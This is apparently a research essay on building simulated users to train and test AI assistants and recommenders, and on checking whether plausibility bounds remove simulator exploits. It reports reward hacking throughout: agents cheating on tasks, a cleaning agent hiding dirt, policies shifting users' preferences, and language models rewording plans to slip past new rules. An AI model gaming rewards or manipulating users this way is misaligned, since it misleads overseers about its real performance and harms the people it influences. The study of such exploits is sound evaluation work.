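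Telling the simulated user how the conversation will end is riskier. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) examine simulators trained on past conversations with labels such as "ends up frustrated". These labels partly reflect what the old assistant did. In their example, one recommendation leads to a purchase 80% of the time and another 20%, and the old assistant made each equally often. A simulator trained on purchase labels learns a 50% success rate, and still predicts 50% when a new assistant always makes the better recommendation. The researchers recommend specifying the user's initial state, such as low patience, and how that state responds to the assistant, then letting the outcome follow. A simulated user in a persuasion test would similarly need a starting belief and a rule for changing it, rather than an instruction to end up unconvinced.

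Narrowing the user's role also helps if the task allows it. The simulated user in the *MultiVerse* benchmark answers direct questions from a fixed set of facts, may correct a wrong detail, and declines to answer anything else. *MultiVerse* cites an earlier benchmark, τ²-bench, which found errors in 40% to 47% of conversations with an inherited simulated user and in 16% in a new domain with a more constrained user. A fixed set of facts works for details such as the time of a dinner, but a persuasion test needs a user whose opinions can change.

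### A belief variable outside the model

Moore and colleagues store the user's beliefs in a separate program. For each of 27 debate topics they built a Bayesian network, which links the main belief to a few others that support it. For example, someone who thinks short videos reduce attention spans is more likely to think social media make people stupid. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, splits each message into separate claims and scores each claim's direction, rhetorical strength and relevance to each belief. For a claim that supports the persuader's goal, the program then updates the odds of each relevant belief:

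new odds = old odds × (1 + *f* × *u*),

where *f* combines strength and relevance, and *u* measures how clearly the claim supports the goal. A claim that points the other way divides the odds instead. The language model then writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

With *f* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.8, one claim multiplies the odds by 1.4 and moves a belief from 0.50 to 0.58. The developer can adjust this rate. Limiting *f* for each claim would not be enough, because five such claims in one message would move the belief to 0.84. The developer would also have to limit the message's combined effect.

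The researchers tested whether weak persuasion worked on the simulated users by comparing GPT-5 with a program that only repeated that the statement was true, or false when it was arguing against it. Repetition moved the beliefs of an ordinary prompted language model by 0.08 more on average than GPT-5's arguments did. In one debate about internet censorship, GPT-5 moved the simulated user's belief by 0.003 and repetition moved it by 0.89. Describing the network of beliefs in the prompt raised the average difference to 0.10. With the separate belief program, repetition moved the user's belief by 0.07 less than GPT-5 did.

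The choice of simulated user also changed which persuader ranked highest. The researchers compared the repeating program with five language models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.5-397B. The program ranked second of six with the ordinary prompted user, first when the prompt described the network, and last with the separate belief program. Training a policy on either prompted user would therefore reward making claims without arguing for them, as in the earlier invented example of a chat assistant that never learns to argue.

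People would plausibly have resisted the repeating program, but no human participants faced it. There is also little evidence that the separate program predicts real people better. GPT-5.4 rated the separate program's conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people's and 65 for the ordinary prompted user's. But when the researchers matched simulated users to real participants with similar starting beliefs, the average error in the resulting beliefs was 0.143 with the program and 0.145 without it.

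*Foundations of Proactive Agents* separates decisions from wording even more strictly. When an assistant asks permission to act, fixed rules approve, decline or defer the request based on the proposed actions, the time, earlier decisions and the user's current trust. The language model only words the answer. The simulator checks permission against the recorded decision, so the assistant gains nothing by getting the model to write something that sounds like consent.

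### Users who disclose only when the agent has earned it

The same idea can limit what a simulated user reveals. Simulated users tend to volunteer personal details, so a companion chatbot can score well just by asking many questions. The benchmark *CompanionBench* (2026) uses a simulated person who opens up only if the chatbot shows empathy. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the full rules. The user has a trust level from 0 to 4. It may reveal only surface facts at levels 0 and 1, feelings as well at 2 and 3, and its deepest vulnerabilities at 4.

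The chatbot reaches level 2 by accurately reflecting what the user feels, and level 3 by doing so for at least two exchanges. For level 4 it must also respond well to a feeling the user has disclosed, without avoiding the subject or lecturing. Judging the user lowers the level by one and makes the user guarded. A chatbot that only asks questions never gets past surface facts, even after a hundred questions, whereas it would eventually extract everything if the only limit were a cap on how much the user reveals per message.

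The rules also have a loophole, because a bland reply drops the user from level 4 to level 1, while a judgmental one drops it only to level 3, a difference Liu and colleagues point out themselves. A policy trained to keep the user talking about feelings would therefore do better to lecture than to reply neutrally.

The researchers used the rules to generate training conversations, then trained a language model to behave the same way without them. Training enforces the limit imperfectly. When the chatbot upset the user, well-trained simulators still revealed deep material in 3% to 8% of sessions, compared with 32% to 37% for an untrained model. When the researchers replaced their simulator with a prompted GPT-5.1, the scores of all 12 chatbots in their test rose by about half a point, but the ranking barely changed, so a developer who checked only the ranking would not have noticed that the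 simulated user had become easier.

The evidence that real people follow these rules is mixed. A simulator trained only on the generated conversations scored 0.61 for how much the chatbot's behavior affected what users revealed, while one trained only on real conversations scored 0.08, where 0 means no effect. The second score may be low because the real conversations contained few examples of good chatbot behavior, which raters found in only 2.3% of them. In 999 real conversations, people were more likely to reveal deep material after the chatbot had met the conditions, but meeting them did not reliably predict how much people eventually revealed. Liu and colleagues also note that people may be less inhibited with an AI than the rules imply. If so, a safety test with this simulated user could miss chatbots that get people to reveal private information without earning their trust.

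## Testing whether a limit removed an exploit or moved it

A policy's score in the simulator does not show whether a bound worked. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a simulated cleaning agent learned to cover dirt, which raised its score without accomplishing its task. A second agent, trained with an added penalty, never covered dirt. Both scored 23, but on the measure the designer cared about, the first agent earned 0 out of 4 and the second earned 2.

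The gridworld provides that second measure directly, but developers who train policies on simulated users rarely have one. They can instead count how often the policy reaches the bound, retrain it at several values of the bound, add up its effects over many sessions, monitor the variables that have no bound, run it with a different user model, and test it on a small number of people. These checks are listed roughly in order of the resources they require, from least to most.

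### How often the policy reaches the bound

If the simulator clips large responses and the policy almost never triggers the clip, the bound is slack and has probably removed no exploit. The same inference fails for a bound that ends the session with a large penalty. A well-trained policy learns to avoid triggering that bound, so the trigger count is zero even though the bound determines what the policy does.

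A high count shows that the bound is constraining the policy, but not that the gain is false, because the best policy may also reach the bound when the user model is accurate.

The number of sessions in which a cap binds can also fall as the exploit grows. In the earlier example of an assistant that raises a belief over 100 sessions, a cap of 0.01 binds in 60 sessions and a cap of 0.05 binds in only 12. The policy still gains more under the looser cap, because the belief reaches its ceiling of 0.8 after those 12 sessions. The developer therefore has to count the ends of the belief scale as bounds too.

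For limits on session length, the useful figure is the share of sessions that reach the maximum. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) compares recommendation methods in a modified version of KuaiSim. In one setting, a request uses up 0.4 units of the user's patience if at least one item gets a positive response and 2 units otherwise. With film-rating data, several methods reached the maximum of 48 requests. A user who starts with 20 units would have this maximum, because 48 successful requests leave 0.8 units and the session ends when patience falls below 1. Session length cannot distinguish between methods that all reach the maximum, and a higher score would mostly reflect the patience setting.

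### Reading a sweep

A sweep retrains the policy at several values of the bound. In the 100-session example, it gives these totals:

| Cap per session | Total reward | Rise per unit of cap since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | |
| 0.01 | 62.3 | 4,230 |
| 0.02 | 71.3 | 900 |
| 0.05 | 76.7 | 180 |

The last column estimates the average shadow price over each interval between caps. Between caps of 0.01 and 0.02, the total rises by 9 points, or 900 per unit of cap. Between 0.02 and 0.05, it rises by 5.4 points, or 180 per unit. The exact shadow price is 1,800 at a cap of 0.01 and 450 at 0.02, so widely spaced caps can understate how steep the curve is at the tightest caps.

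When a small change in the cap changes the reward a lot, the conclusion can depend on which cap is chosen. Suppose another policy earns 70 points without changing the user's belief. The persuading policy beats it only if the cap is above about 0.0175. If the behavioral data are consistent with any cap from 0.01 to 0.02, they don't establish which policy is better, and a developer who reports only the result at 0.02 has determined the winner by choosing the cap. If the data support a range from 0.02 to 0.05 instead, the persuading policy wins throughout.

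A small gain from loosening the cap does not by itself show that the cap removed the exploit. At a cap of 0.05, the gain from loosening is small because the policy already earns most of the 80 points it could earn with no cap. A sweep should therefore include a cap of zero as a baseline. Halving the cap from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces the gain over that baseline from 51.3 points to 42.3, so the policy keeps 82% of the gain by taking smaller steps.

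The curve would look the same if real beliefs moved this way, so a sweep cannot show whether the surviving gain is an exploit.

The developer has to retrain the policy at each value of the bound, because an old policy may fail under a new bound only because it hasn't adapted to it. Suppose a simulated user ignores opinions more than 0.2 away from its own, and the policy has learned to place each message just inside that distance. If the developer narrows the distance to 0.1 and reruns the same policy, the user ignores every message and the exploit seems to be gone. A retrained policy would place its messages just under 0.1 away and move the user again, in steps half as large.

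*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) repeats its simulations of opinion change with users' susceptibility at 0.9 and at 0.2. The recommender had a much smaller effect on the less susceptible users, but the patterns were similar. This suggests that the size of the effect depends on the exact setting but the patterns do not. Two values are too few to show where an exploit becomes harder to carry out.

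### Totals over sessions and months

A per-session limit can lower every per-session figure and leave the total unchanged if the policy brings users back more often. For example, if a cap shortens sessions by 80% but users visit five times as often, their total daily minutes stay the same. The developer therefore needs to measure each user's total minutes, visits and belief change over at least the period for which the policy earns reward.

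Longer runs can also expose differences that short ones miss. Suh and colleagues compared an assistant trained with a role-playing user to one trained with a user model fitted to real messages. When both assistants talked to the fitted user, the gap between their scores widened as conversations got longer. When they talked to the role-playing user, the gap stayed about the same, because that user's later messages were no harder to answer than its early ones. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which measures how often language-model agents cheat on tasks, found little cheating in chains of one or two steps and a sharp increase at five.

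Long-run totals take a long time to measure with real users. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes a live test of a policy that ranks podcasts by expected long-term listening. In the eighth week, users who got this policy listened to 1.7% more minutes of podcasts. According to the paper, measurements taken early in such a test might severely underestimate the long-term effect.

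A simulator can cover eight weeks in seconds, but its totals depend on assumptions that have little data behind them, such as how fast beliefs drift back between sessions. So the developer should vary that rate along with the cap.

### Where the gain might have gone

If a retrained policy recovers some of the reward that a bound removed, the next step is to find out which variable it is using. Suppose a limit on how fast simulated users' interests can change cuts a shopping policy's score from 100 to 60, and retraining brings it back to 85. The developer notices that the users now trust the assistant more, so she holds trust constant and retrains again. If the score is now 62, 23 of the 25 recovered points depended on trust.

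A policy can also influence a user indirectly, through other users. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates 10,000 people who influence each other and also receive recommendations. Some users click less when they notice their opinions drifting, which reduces the recommender's direct influence. But their opinions do not generally return to where they started, because they still hear from others whose opinions have moved. A developer who tracked only clicks would miss this indirect influence.

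Blocking several ways to cheat at once can prevent most cheating. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a set of restrictions on the agents' environment reduced the rate of cheating by 87.7%, from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the agents still completed about 83% of tasks. The most effective single restriction reduced cheating by 41.5%. However, the benchmark tested models that had already been trained, including OpenAI's o3. These models did not switch to other ways of cheating, but a model trained in the restricted environment might still learn some.

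Holding variables constant works only for variables that the user model contains. If the model has no variable for boredom, researchers can't tell from a log of its variables that a policy is boring people.

### The same policy with a different user

Ie and colleagues ran this kind of test on SlateQ. They trained policies on a simulated user who compares all three documents in a list and chooses according to interest. They then ran the policies on a simulated user who reads down the list, pays 35% less attention at each position and may pick a document before seeing the rest.

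| Policy | Return, original user | Return, new user | Lead over short-sighted policy, original user | Lead, new user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 166.3 | 163.6 | | |
| SARSA, simple lists | 168.4 | 166.8 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Q-learning, simple lists | 168.4 | 166.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Q-learning, exact calculation in training only | 169.0 | 167.5 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Q-learning, exact calculation in training and use | 174.6 | 167.6 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

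Every policy earned less with the new user, and every policy's gain over random lists shrank. The lead over the short-sighted policy shrank for the best policy but grew for the other three. The best policy calculates the ideal list for the way the original user chooses. The policy in the row above it is trained the same way but just shows the highest-scoring documents. It trailed the best policy by 5.6 points with the original user and by 0.1 with the new one, so almost all the benefit of the exact calculation depended on how the user chose. If real people read down lists, most of that benefit was a mild simulator exploit.

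Ie and colleagues also report that SARSA and Q-learning swapped ranks, and suggest that Q-learning relies more on the assumed choice rule during training than SARSA does. The figures give little support for a reversal. The two methods tied at 168.4 with the original user and differed by 0.3 points with the new one. The same SARSA variant scored 170.7 with the original user in another of the team's comparisons, so a difference of 0.3 could easily be chance.

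Both users had the same 200-unit time budget and the same refund for good documents, so the test provides no evidence about those limits. To test a limit, the developer needs a second user who differs in the response that the limit restricts. At DiDi, a held-out simulator made the same errors about bonuses as the other simulators, so it confirmed a gain that was probably false. The second user does not have to be realistic. Yao and colleagues describe test users whose attraction or aversion to one attribute, such as popularity, can be adjusted. A developer could use such users to isolate a single response.

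Testing policies with a different simulated user is more useful for comparing them than for measuring how good they are. With the role-playing user, Suh and colleagues' two trained assistants scored 88.5 and 88.7, practically a tie. With the fitted user they scored 72.9 and 82.5, and people preferred the higher-scoring assistant in 57.3% of comparisons, so there was a real difference that the first pair of scores didn't show. But the weaker assistant also scored higher than the untrained one with the fitted user, and people did not detect that improvement.

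The result can depend on when training stops. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), researchers trained one agent with a 20-billion-parameter model playing the customer and another with a 120-billion-parameter model. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent outscored the other when tested with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, this pattern had disappeared. Each score came from 34 tasks run three times, so the differences amount to four and nine runs out of 102. If the runs were independent, the standard error of a difference would be about seven points. The researchers trained each agent only once and do not treat either customer as reliably better.

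Repeating the test at several points in training and with several users makes it more convincing. In the *LOGIGEN* experiment, the agent's score with an unfamiliar customer peaked and then fell, so a single early test would have missed the problem. *MIMESIS* reports the same ranking of three training methods with all nine of its evaluation users. With GPT-5.6 as the user, for example, the methods scored 26.9, 31.1 and 32.4. The scores still need inspection, because Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user in some persuasion tasks, which affected its results.

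### Checking a learned user against a known one

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues found a way to measure a user model's error directly. They built simulated people whose preferences changed by known rules, and treated them as real users. They then trained a second user model on records of what these people had seen and chosen, without showing it their preferences. Because they knew the rules, they could compare the second model's predictions with what would actually have happened.

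They measured enjoyment of the chosen items in three ways: by the user's current preferences, by the preferences the user started with, and by "natural" preferences, meaning those the user would have developed with random recommendations. These are the results for policies trained directly on the people with known rules:

| Enjoyment according to | Short-sighted policy | Long-horizon policy | Long-horizon policy with penalty |
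|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum, as reported | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon policy's sum is 35% lower than the short-sighted policy's, which is 40% lower than the penalized policy's. Subtracting the third row from the first gives each policy's distance from natural preference shifts, which is 3.70 for the short-sighted policy, 8.58 for the long-horizon policy and 0.71 for the penalized policy. The long-horizon policy scored best on users' current preferences because it had changed those preferences, and users with their natural preferences would have disliked what it showed them.

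The penalized policy's advantage is weaker evidence because the researchers trained it to maximize this same sum. The comparison between the other two policies is better evidence because neither was trained on that sum. The environment also rewarded manipulation, since users with certain preferences were more predictable and so easier to satisfy. The result shows that the measure can detect manipulation, but not how common manipulation is.

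The researchers also trained policies on the learned user model. It predicted a sum of 7.17 for the unpenalized policy, but the true sum was 3.36. Almost all of the error was in natural preferences, where the model predicted 1.48 and the true value was −1.83. For current preferences, it predicted 6.49 and the true value was 6.40. A developer who checked only whether users enjoyed the items as much as predicted would have judged the model excellent and missed how far the policy had shifted users' preferences.

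For the penalized policy, the learned model predicted 15.15 and the true value was 15.52. The error was probably smaller because this policy kept users closer to preferences that were common in the training data. The model still ranked the two policies correctly.

In 2024, Hsu and colleagues similarly checked their YouTube Music simulator against real people, but under a policy that barely changed behavior.

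### Penalizing influence instead of bounding the user

Carroll and colleagues' penalty lets the simulated user change quickly, so the developer can measure how much influence remains. With a bound, the simulated user may change only slightly because the policy is harmless or because the bound prevented a larger change.

The penalty also blocks some changes that people would welcome. Suppose a listener's enjoyment of pop stays at 0.5. Their enjoyment of jazz starts at 0.2 and would rise to 0.8 if they heard enough of it, but only to 0.25 with random recommendations. If all three measures count equally, a pop track scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 points. A jazz track scores only 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.25 = 1.25, even once enjoyment of jazz has reached 0.8, so the policy keeps playing pop. Giving more weight to current enjoyment would let it play jazz, but would also reward manipulation more, because the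 formula doesn't distinguish changes the listener would approve of from those they wouldn't.

### A small test with people

A small live test can refute a large simulated gain but can rarely confirm a small one. Hsu and colleagues tested their new YouTube Music policy on about 134,000 real users and estimated that it changed the number of artists selected by −0.76%, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.05% to 3.04%. Even this test was too small to detect the 1.17% increase that followed the launch. The width of such an interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of users, so a test on about 1,340 users would have had a margin of error of roughly 40 percentage points, which is narrow enough to cast doubt on a simulated gain of 100%.

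Small live tests are also poor at ranking similar policies. Hsu and colleagues divided a larger live experiment into three periods, and each gave a different ranking of the same three policies. Their simulator's ranking matched that of the whole experiment. This is weak evidence for the simulator, because the whole experiment's differences between policies were also within the margin of error, and a random ranking of three policies would match one time in six.

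In Suh and colleagues' study, at least 90 people compared each pair of assistants, making at least 450 choices per pair. The assistant trained with the role-playing user had a win rate of 50.6%, with a confidence interval of 46.5% to 54.9%. A slight real improvement is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

Neither kind of test lasts long enough to detect an exploit that builds up over months. People may also prefer an assistant that influences them in ways they would object to if they noticed.

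### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied a plausibility bound on a simulated user, retrained the policy at each value and measured how much of the exploit came back in another form. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* has two patience settings, but it uses them to compare recommendation methods.

The closest evidence comes from *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers trained language models to write plans that score well under simulated regulations, such as an airline's ticket rules. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it, and plans that broke an added rule earned nothing. In five settings they continued for 100 rounds. Scores usually peaked early, and the lower scores of many later plans suggest that the rules removed part of the gain. But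 the models kept finding new loopholes, and later plans often used the same trick in wording that complied with the new rules. In a separate test, making the penalties in the scoring up to 20 times as large delayed the first loophole but barely reduced the number of known loopholes the models found. The parallel with simulated users is loose because the added rules restricted the models' plans, not a simulated person's responses.

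A direct experiment would need two simulated users. The *reference user* would follow known rules and have no bound. The *flawed user* would be identical except for a deliberate error, such as believing bare assertions. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines a gap that would measure the exploit:

*g* = (policy's score with the flawed user) − (its score with the reference user).

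The two scores need a common scale, and Wahi suggests subtracting the gap for an untrained policy, so that an error that raises every score equally doesn't count. The experimenter would measure *g*₀ for a policy trained and tested without the bound, *g*₁ for the same policy after adding the bound to the flawed user, and *g*₂ for a policy retrained with the bound. The share of the exploit that moved is then

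(*g*₂ − *g*₁) / (*g*₀ − *g*₁).

If the three gaps were 40, 8 and 30 points, the bound would initially remove 32 points, and retraining would then restore 22 of them, or 69%.

The experiment should cover at least five values of the bound, short and long series of sessions, and several training runs for each combination. The flawed user should have an unbounded variable, such as trust, that policies could exploit instead. Both users should also share a real weakness, to show whether the bound hides it. Another group of policies could train on the flawed user after the experimenter has corrected its error, which would show how much better the correction works than the bound.

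Deliberate errors may be too easy to contain. In Liu and colleagues' study, the models soon stopped finding new loopholes in regulations with planted flaws, whereas regulations based on real regulations had several interacting weaknesses. A second stage should therefore fit the user model to real records, so that nobody knows the model's errors in advance, and replace the reference user with people. These people would need to try only the untrained policy, the policy trained without the bound and the one retrained with it.
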